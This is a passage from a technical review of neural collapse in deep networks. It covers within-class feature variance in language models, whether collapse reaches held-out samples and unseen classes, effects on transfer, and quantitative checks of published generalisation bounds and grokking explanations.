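| Different contexts with the same next token | 88.5% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 5.1% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Different categories | 6.4% | 7.4% | 27.6% |

In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance was within next-token classes, and the scatter within classes was about 4 to 11 times the scatter between them, with each class weighted by its frequency. GPT-2 XL was an exception because its class means lay almost on one line. The classes are therefore very far from point collapse, and larger models did not consistently come closer to it.

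These variances measure distances from means, so they do not separate differences in direction from differences in length. They also measure categories from the overall mean, so they cannot show whether uncentred class means are orthogonal. Abrahao withdrew simplex-frame evidence from an earlier version of the paper because it relied on the average cosine after centring.

Features can usefully vary within a next-token class because many tokens can follow the same text, whereas an image of a cat has one correct label. For example, "house" can follow both "She walked back to the" and "They sold the", but the probabilities of other continuations differ. If both contexts had the same feature, the model would have to predict the same probabilities for both.

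Abrahao makes part of this argument precise. If the choice between two tokens in a category depends on the context, the features must vary at least in proportion to the information the context gives about the choice. The proof covers categories of two tokens, and the extension to larger ones is a conjecture.

The spread of token means within a category increased with this information in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens, but the total variance did not. The measurements thus support the theory for the differences between tokens, which account for only 4% to 13% of the variance. They provide less evidence about the cause of the much larger variation between contexts.

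The degree of collapse in language models also rises and falls during training. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to between 5% and 7%. It later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes examined.

Next-token prediction can still lead towards collapse under simpler conditions. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that scatter within classes decreased over training in small transformers when every class had the same number of examples. The class means also tended to move towards a simplex frame, especially in larger models. The overall mean was subtracted before measuring, so the results support a simplex frame rather than an orthogonal one. Abrahao describes the setting as synthetic, and its equal class sizes differ from real text, where a few tokens are extremely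 common and most are rare.

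## Whether held-out samples reach the same directions

Training pulls together the features of the training samples, but the definition of neural collapse does not require the features of new samples to join them. Chan and colleagues reported that new points from their Gaussian clusters landed on the training clusters. In one test on digits, however, ReduNet misclassified 39% of new digits after its training digits had become nearly orthogonal.

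### Correct, tight, and on the training directions

Three claims about held-out samples are easy to confuse: that the network classifies them correctly, that each class's features cluster tightly, and that these clusters lie on the training directions. Suppose all training features have length one, those of class A point to 0 degrees and those of class B to 90 degrees, and the classifier's boundary is at 45 degrees. The held-out features could then look like this:

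| Held-out features | Classified correctly | Tightly clustered | On their class's training direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spread evenly from 0° to 40°, B from 50° to 90° | All | No | Almost none |
| A at 30°, B at 60° | All | Yes | None |
| A at 90°, B at 0° | None | Yes | None |

With A at 30 degrees and B at 60, both held-out classes have collapsed and accuracy is perfect, but the classes are only 30 degrees apart, not orthogonal like the training classes. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network can also be constructed to collapse its training set perfectly but send test samples to the wrong class means, as in the last row.

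A short identity separates tightness from position. If $\mu$ is the mean of a class's training features, $\nu$ the mean of its held-out features and $h$ a held-out feature, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\nu\rVert^2+\lVert\nu-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the scatter of the held-out class, and the second is its displacement from the training class. For class A in the first row of the table, the scatter is 0.04 and the displacement is 0.12. In the second row, they are 0 and 0.27. The second row would look perfect in a study that measured only scatter around the held-out means.

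### What overlap between classes allows

When classes overlap, no network can send every new sample to the direction of its own class. For example, two equally likely Gaussian clusters in the plane could have means (1, 0) and (0, 1). The boundary halfway between them is the line $y = x$, which is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$ from each mean. Scaling the points to length one does not move any of them across this line.

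| Spread of each cluster | Distance to the boundary | Share of new points that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 7.1 standard deviations | Less than one in a trillion |
| Variance 0.1 (standard deviation 0.316) | 2.2 standard deviations | 1.3% |

The earlier figure of 2.5% for the wider clusters is twice as high because it counts points closer to the other class's whole line, including the half on the far side of the origin.

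A network gives the same input the same feature regardless of its label. If a point at 50 degrees can come from either class, its feature cannot lie on both classes' directions. For the wider clusters, the halfway boundary is the best possible rule, so no feature map can put more than 98.7% of new points on the correct direction, even with more training data.

Continuity imposes a weaker restriction. A network with continuous layers must map some possible inputs to points between the class directions, because Gaussian clusters scaled to the circle reach every angle, however narrow they are, and a continuous function cannot map a whole circle onto just two separate points. With a standard deviation of 0.1, such inputs can be so rare that no experiment would encounter one.

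### The case that test collapse does not happen

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, concluded that neural collapse is mainly a property of optimisation and not of generalisation. They define collapse by what happens as the number of training steps goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed:

- **Train collapse:** the features of all training samples of a class converge to one point, and different classes have different points.
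- **Weak test collapse:** the feature of a new sample converges to one of $K$ points, with probability one. It may be the wrong point.
- **Strong test collapse:** the feature of a new sample converges to the point of its Bayes-optimal class, which is the most probable label for that input.

By definition, both kinds of test collapse must occur for every training set size. This makes the strong version practically impossible, because even a network trained on ten images would have to contain a perfect classifier. The weak version is possible in principle, because one can train an ordinary classifier and add layers that replace its feature vector with a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Every new sample is then mapped to one of $K$ orthogonal vectors, even if the predictions are random.

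Hui and colleagues also argue that a network can be accurate without collapse on either training or test data. Networks trained on each sample at most once never fit their training set closely enough to collapse, but they can be as accurate as networks that do collapse.

They trained a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG network on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. They used cross-entropy loss without data augmentation and trained for 80,000 steps of 128 images, about 205 passes through CIFAR-10. All networks reached zero training error and a loss below 0.00001.

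The ratio of traces, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, measures train collapse and strong test collapse. The strong test version uses the means of the test features. The weak version ignores the labels, groups the test features into $K$ clusters with k-means, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

The test features remained noticeably scattered in every setting, much more than the training features. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weak measure was lower than the strong one but did not approach zero. Some scatter also remained in the training features on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. Hui and colleagues plot all these values as curves but do not tabulate them.

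Hui and colleagues also varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, stopping each run when the loss reached 0.000001. Larger training sets gave less scatter among test features but more among training features. They caution that the difference in training scatter may come from stopping at a finite time, since they expect training scatter to vanish for every training set size as training continues indefinitely.

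### What the test measures leave open

Misclassified samples alone can keep the strong measure high. Suppose a ten-class network maps every test sample exactly to one of ten orthogonal vectors of equal length, with 10% of each class spread evenly over the nine wrong vectors. The strong measure would be 0.27, even though every feature would lie on a class direction and the weak measure would be 0.

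The same problem affects networks that satisfy the definition of strong test collapse. The definition uses each sample's Bayes-optimal class, but the measure groups samples by their actual labels. For the two wide Gaussian clusters, a network that sends each point to its Bayes-optimal direction would have a strong measure of 0.053, because it would send 1.3% of each class to the other class's direction.

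Since the weak measure also stayed above zero on CIFAR-10, wrong assignments cannot explain all the scatter in that experiment. But both measures rise even when features differ only in length. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against point collapse on test data, but weaker evidence against directional collapse.

The strong measure compares test features with the test means, and the weak one compares them with cluster centres found in the test features. Neither uses the training means, so the experiments do not measure how much of the distance between a test feature and its training direction is scatter within the class and how much is displacement of the whole class.

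### The case that test collapse is slow

Han and colleagues, the group that first reported neural collapse, describe similar measurements differently. They computed NC1 on test data for networks trained with squared error and with cross-entropy, on the same five datasets and three network families. They report that collapse visibly occurs on test data for multiple combinations of network and dataset, but much more slowly than on training data. Final NC1 values were larger on test data than on training data and rose roughly with the difficulty of the dataset.

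They call this exploration preliminary and decline to explain the result. They add, without showing the data, that the other parts of neural collapse behave similarly on test data. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), they again describe collapse on test data as real but much slower, and say they hope to use it to predict a network's test performance.

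Training past zero error usually improved accuracy on new data. Across the 15 networks trained with squared error, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.96 percentage points from when training error first reached zero to the end of training. The largest gain was from 85.2% to 92.7%, for a ResNet on SVHN, while a DenseNet on the same dataset lost 0.4 points. Even after this additional training, the three networks on STL-10 misclassified between 33% and 40% of test images, so not all of the test features can lie on the directions of their correct classes.

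Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about what "collapse" means. Han and colleagues use the word for a visible decrease, while Hui and colleagues require convergence to zero. A test curve that falls slowly and remains well above the training curve therefore counts as collapse under the first definition but not the second.

The formulas differ too. Han and colleagues use the original NC1, while Hui and colleagues use the ratio of traces, which also counts scatter in directions where the class means don't differ. The two measures could therefore change differently in the same network.

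It is still unknown whether test scatter would eventually reach zero or level off above it if training continued, because both groups stopped after a few hundred passes through the data. When classes overlap, though, the limit on how many test samples can reach the correct direction applies no matter how long training lasts.

### New samples and new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, report that collapse extends to new samples and even to classes absent from training. They measure it with the class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV. For two classes with feature variances $\mathrm{Var}_1$ and $\mathrm{Var}_2$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it is

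$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2}{2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}.$$

For two classes of equal size, the CDNV is a quarter of the ratio of traces, and like that ratio it combines tightness and separation in one number. In the earlier six-point example, the CDNV is 0.0073 before the map.

Their first theorem bounds the CDNV for new samples, $V_{\text{new}}$, by the value for training samples, $V_{\text{train}}$. It uses two gaps: $\epsilon_1$ is the distance between the average training feature of a class and the average over its whole distribution, and $\epsilon_2$ is the corresponding difference in mean squared length. If both classes have the same gaps and means of length one, the bound is approximately

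$$V_{\text{new}}\le(V_{\text{train}}+B)(1+A)^2,\qquad A=\frac{2\epsilon_1}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert},\quad B=\frac{\epsilon_2+2\epsilon_1+\epsilon_1^2}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}.$$

A small $\epsilon_1$ means the held-out class mean is close to the training mean, so the theorem assumes much of what one would want to prove about directions. However, Galanti and colleagues show that for ReLU networks with bounded weights, both gaps typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training samples per class.

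A second result uses the CDNV to bound classification error. If a classifier picks the nearest of $k$ class means, each estimated from $n$ samples, its expected error is at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$. For ten classes, this bound is uninformative unless $V$ is below about 0.007, because it otherwise exceeds 1.

Even optimistic assumptions do not make the combination informative for ordinary datasets:

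- Suppose the training features have collapsed perfectly onto orthogonal unit vectors.
- Let both gaps equal $\sqrt{\ln(80)/m}$, which corresponds to 95% confidence and leaves out all factors for the network's size and weights.
- With 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the gaps are 0.030 and the bound on $V_{\text{new}}$ is 0.049.
- The resulting bound on the error is 7, or 700%.

With these assumptions, the error bound falls below 100% only at about 210,000 samples per class. The theorem relates training collapse to held-out collapse, but it does not guarantee held-out collapse in the accompanying experiments.

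Galanti and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 classes from four image datasets, and averaged the results over 20 random starts. During training, the CDNV fell for the training images, new images of the same classes, and classes the network had never seen. For unseen classes, it stayed relatively large on every dataset except EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

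Hui and colleagues object that this is not test collapse under their definition, because the CDNV does not converge to zero at a fixed training set size. Galanti and colleagues mainly claim that held-out variance decreases and should become small with enough training data. The two papers agree that more training data makes held-out features cluster more tightly.

For unseen classes, the theory also assumes that the old and new classes come from the same distribution over classes. The theorem requires a minimum distance between the means of any two possible classes, which Galanti and colleagues say they cannot guarantee. Kothapalli describes a later version for ReLU networks that likewise needs many training classes and many samples in each. This version includes terms for the network's depth and weights.

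### Whether collapse helps or harms transfer

Transfer means reusing a network's features for a new task. Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse makes this easier because tightly clustered classes need few labelled examples. In their tests, a linear classifier trained on five labelled images from each of five unseen classes reached 72.0% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and 81.5% on CIFAR-FS, where guessing would give 20%.

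Hui and colleagues argue that collapse can discard information that a new task needs. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and its features collapse to two points for all new images. A classifier that uses these features can output at most two labels, so its accuracy on the original ten classes cannot exceed 20%.

They tested a milder version in two experiments:

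- A fully connected network learned to tell odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images. They then retrained it on 500 other images to recognise all ten digits.
- A ResNet-18 learned to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then retrained it on 10,000 other images to recognise all eight classes.

In both, they saved the network at several points during the first task and started the second from each saved version. Versions with tighter training features gave lower accuracy on the second task.

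This is evidence that too much training on a coarse task can harm transfer, but it does not show that collapse is the cause, because later versions had also trained for longer, which could have changed the earlier layers in other ways. The 20% ceiling does not apply to these experiments because the retraining changed the whole network. The MNIST test used only 100 images, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is 3 percentage points.

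Galanti and colleagues tested transfer from many classes to other classes of a similar kind, whereas Hui and colleagues tested transfer from two broad classes to their subclasses. Galanti and colleagues found that networks trained on more classes had looser training features but transferred better. Tight training features are therefore not a reliable sign of good transfer in either set of experiments.

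In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) offer a more recent explanation based only on scatter that could confuse two classes, which they measure as variance along the line through the two class means. This variance is 0 in the earlier example, where one class has features (1, 5) and (1, −5) and the other has (−1, 5) and (−1, −5), while the ordinary CDNV is 6.25. They found that self-supervised networks, which train without class labels, develop low variance along such lines even when the ordinary CDNV remains large. Their error bounds based on this variance closely track the error of classifiers trained on a few labels.

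Luthra and colleagues' results allow a class to spread widely at right angles to the line between the class means, so they do not show that each class has a single direction, despite the word "directional" in the paper's title. The paper also proves that if one set of features supports several independent tasks with low variance along the line between the means, the lines that separate the classes in different tasks are nearly orthogonal, but this does not determine the angle between two classes in the same task.

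### Small test error on well-separated data

In *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli prove that training collapse and small test error can occur together. Their network has an extremely wide first layer, then a layer that outputs the features, and a linear classifier. For each class $k$, the data must allow a vector $u_k$ of limited length such that

$$u_k^\top x\ge\tau\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in class } k,\qquad u_k^\top x<-\tau\ \text{ for every other } x.$$

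This condition rules out overlap between classes and requires a gap of width at least $2\tau/\lVert u_k\rVert$ around each boundary. Gaussian clusters violate it because they have no sharp edge. Four evenly spaced classes on a circle also violate it, because no line through the origin separates one class from the other three.

The training procedure in the theorem has two stages. The first keeps the classifier fixed and finds the best possible feature layers for a loss with weight penalties and random noise. The second trains all the layers together by gradient flow with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error is then at most

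$$C\ln(C'n/\delta_0)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}}+6q\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of training samples, $q$ is the number of classes, and $C$ and $C'$ do not depend on $n$. After enough training, the within-class share of the training features' variance is almost always at most $\delta_0$.

The second term of the bound has no unknown constants, so one can calculate it for realistic cases. With 95% confidence it gives:

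| Classes | Training samples | Second term alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 52% |
| 10 | 5,000,000 | 5% |

For two classes and 1,000 samples, the bound allows more error than guessing. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, it allows at least 52% error, and the first term raises this further. The bound becomes useful only with few classes or millions of samples.

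The theorem also requires extremely weak penalties and noise. For $\delta_0 = 0.01$ and 50,000 samples, their strength would be about $10^{-57}$ if the theorem's unknown constants were 1. Wu and Mondelli's experiments use weight penalties of 0.0001.

The proof shows that training features collapse and that new samples are classified correctly, but not that new samples cluster tightly or lie on the training directions. It requires the data to be separated. Wu and Mondelli note that training collapse does not imply small test error, and Hong and Ling give an example of collapsed classifiers with an error close to one half.

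### From training scatter to population scatter

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, address held-out scatter more directly. They study the variance of each class's features over its whole distribution, which they call the population within-class variance. They first divide all features by the largest possible feature length, so this variance lies between 0 and 1.

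Their first result bounds the test error. For each pair of classes, let $v$ be the population variance of the true class, and let $m$ be the distance from its mean to the boundary, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. The chance of confusing the two classes is at most $1/(1+m^2/v)$. If the class means are orthogonal with length one and the classifier's weights match them, $m^2$ is 1/2. A variance of 0.01 then gives a bound of 2% for two classes and 18% for ten. Reducing the variance to 0.0001 lowers the ten-class bound to 0.2%.

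This bound is informative if one knows the population variance. Tight held-out clusters are not enough, because a cluster whose mean lies on the wrong side of the boundary has $m=0$, which makes the bound 100%.

The second result connects population variance to training variance. For a class with $n_c$ training samples, the difference is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_c}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_c}}+\frac{\Pi B_x}{B_g}\,\Lambda\,\ln(n_c)\sqrt{\ln d_{\max}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{K}{\delta}+\ln\ln(\Pi\Lambda)}\right].$$

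Here $B_x$ limits the length of the inputs, $B_g$ is the largest feature length, and $d_{\max}$ is the width of the widest layer, including the input. $\Pi$ is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector, and $\Lambda$ grows with the number and size of the weight matrices.

The network that Sakamoto and Sato trained on MNIST has three layers before the classifier, and its widest layer is the input, with 784 numbers. The factor $\Pi B_x/B_g$ is never below 1, and for three layers $\Lambda$ is never below 5.2. With 6,000 images per class and a constant of 1, the middle term is then at least 1.5. Both variances always lie between 0 and 1, so the bound does not constrain them for this network.

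The minimum for $\Lambda$ is also unrealistic, because it describes weight matrices that respond to only one input unit. If every layer preserved lengths as far as its shape allows, $\Lambda$ would be about 1,350 and the bound about 390. Even with the minimum, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 would require roughly 750 million images per class. The formula shows that the difference shrinks as the training set grows, but it cannot guarantee collapse on held-out samples for datasets such as MNIST.

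### Delayed generalisation

Sakamoto and Sato use these results to explain grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. They build on Jacot and colleagues' analysis of wide networks with weight decay. The number of steps that guarantees a low training loss does not depend on the weight decay $\lambda$, while the number that guarantees small training scatter grows as $1/\lambda$. With a weight decay of 0.01, the second number is on the order of 100 times the first, other factors being equal.

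These step counts are sufficient but not necessary, so they are consistent with collapse coming much later than a good fit but don't show that it has to. The result also relies on the assumptions of Jacot and colleagues, including a smooth activation function.

The experiments used ReLU networks and a different optimiser, AdamW, with initial weights eight times the usual size to induce grokking. On MNIST, the training scatter fell at about the time test accuracy rose, and stronger weight decay made both happen earlier. The condition number of the matrix of uncentred class means approached 1. This is direct evidence that the training means approached an orthogonal frame rather than a simplex frame, whose condition number would be infinite.

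Held-out digits also clustered more tightly, but not as completely as the training digits. Sakamoto and Sato describe the training features as collapsed into single points after 100,000 steps, when training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88%. The other 12% of test digits were therefore on the wrong side of a class boundary, even though the training class means were nearly orthogonal.

Other experiments show that collapse and generalisation can happen at different times. Han, Adilova and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Its training features began to cluster while the network was still memorising, before accuracy on new sums rose. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on tight clusters. The penalty prevented collapse and moved the angles between classes far from a simplex frame, but validation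 accuracy did not change.

So tighter training clusters may accompany better accuracy in one setting but be unnecessary for it in another. Part of the difference in timing could come from the measures, because Han, Adilova and colleagues divide scatter by the distance between class means, while Sakamoto and Sato do not.

### Recent measurements

Many studies still measure only training features. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that NC1 fell by two to three orders of magnitude in networks with six hidden layers, and it computes all its quantities on the training set. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* also defines its measures for training examples.

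*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) compares within-class variance with test accuracy in networks that classify textures, and finds that lower variance tends to accompany higher accuracy. Its measure, much like the original NC1, gives less weight to directions that do not affect the classifier. The correlation does not give the angle between new features and the training directions.

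*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares NC1 on training and held-out data for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA (a collection of portraits), and for the language model BERT on two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. On all four datasets, the training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other.

The held-out values were close to the training values because the training features had not collapsed either. NC1 fell during the first few passes and then stayed roughly constant for the usual length of training. Networks trained this way have no sharply defined training directions for held-out samples to reach.
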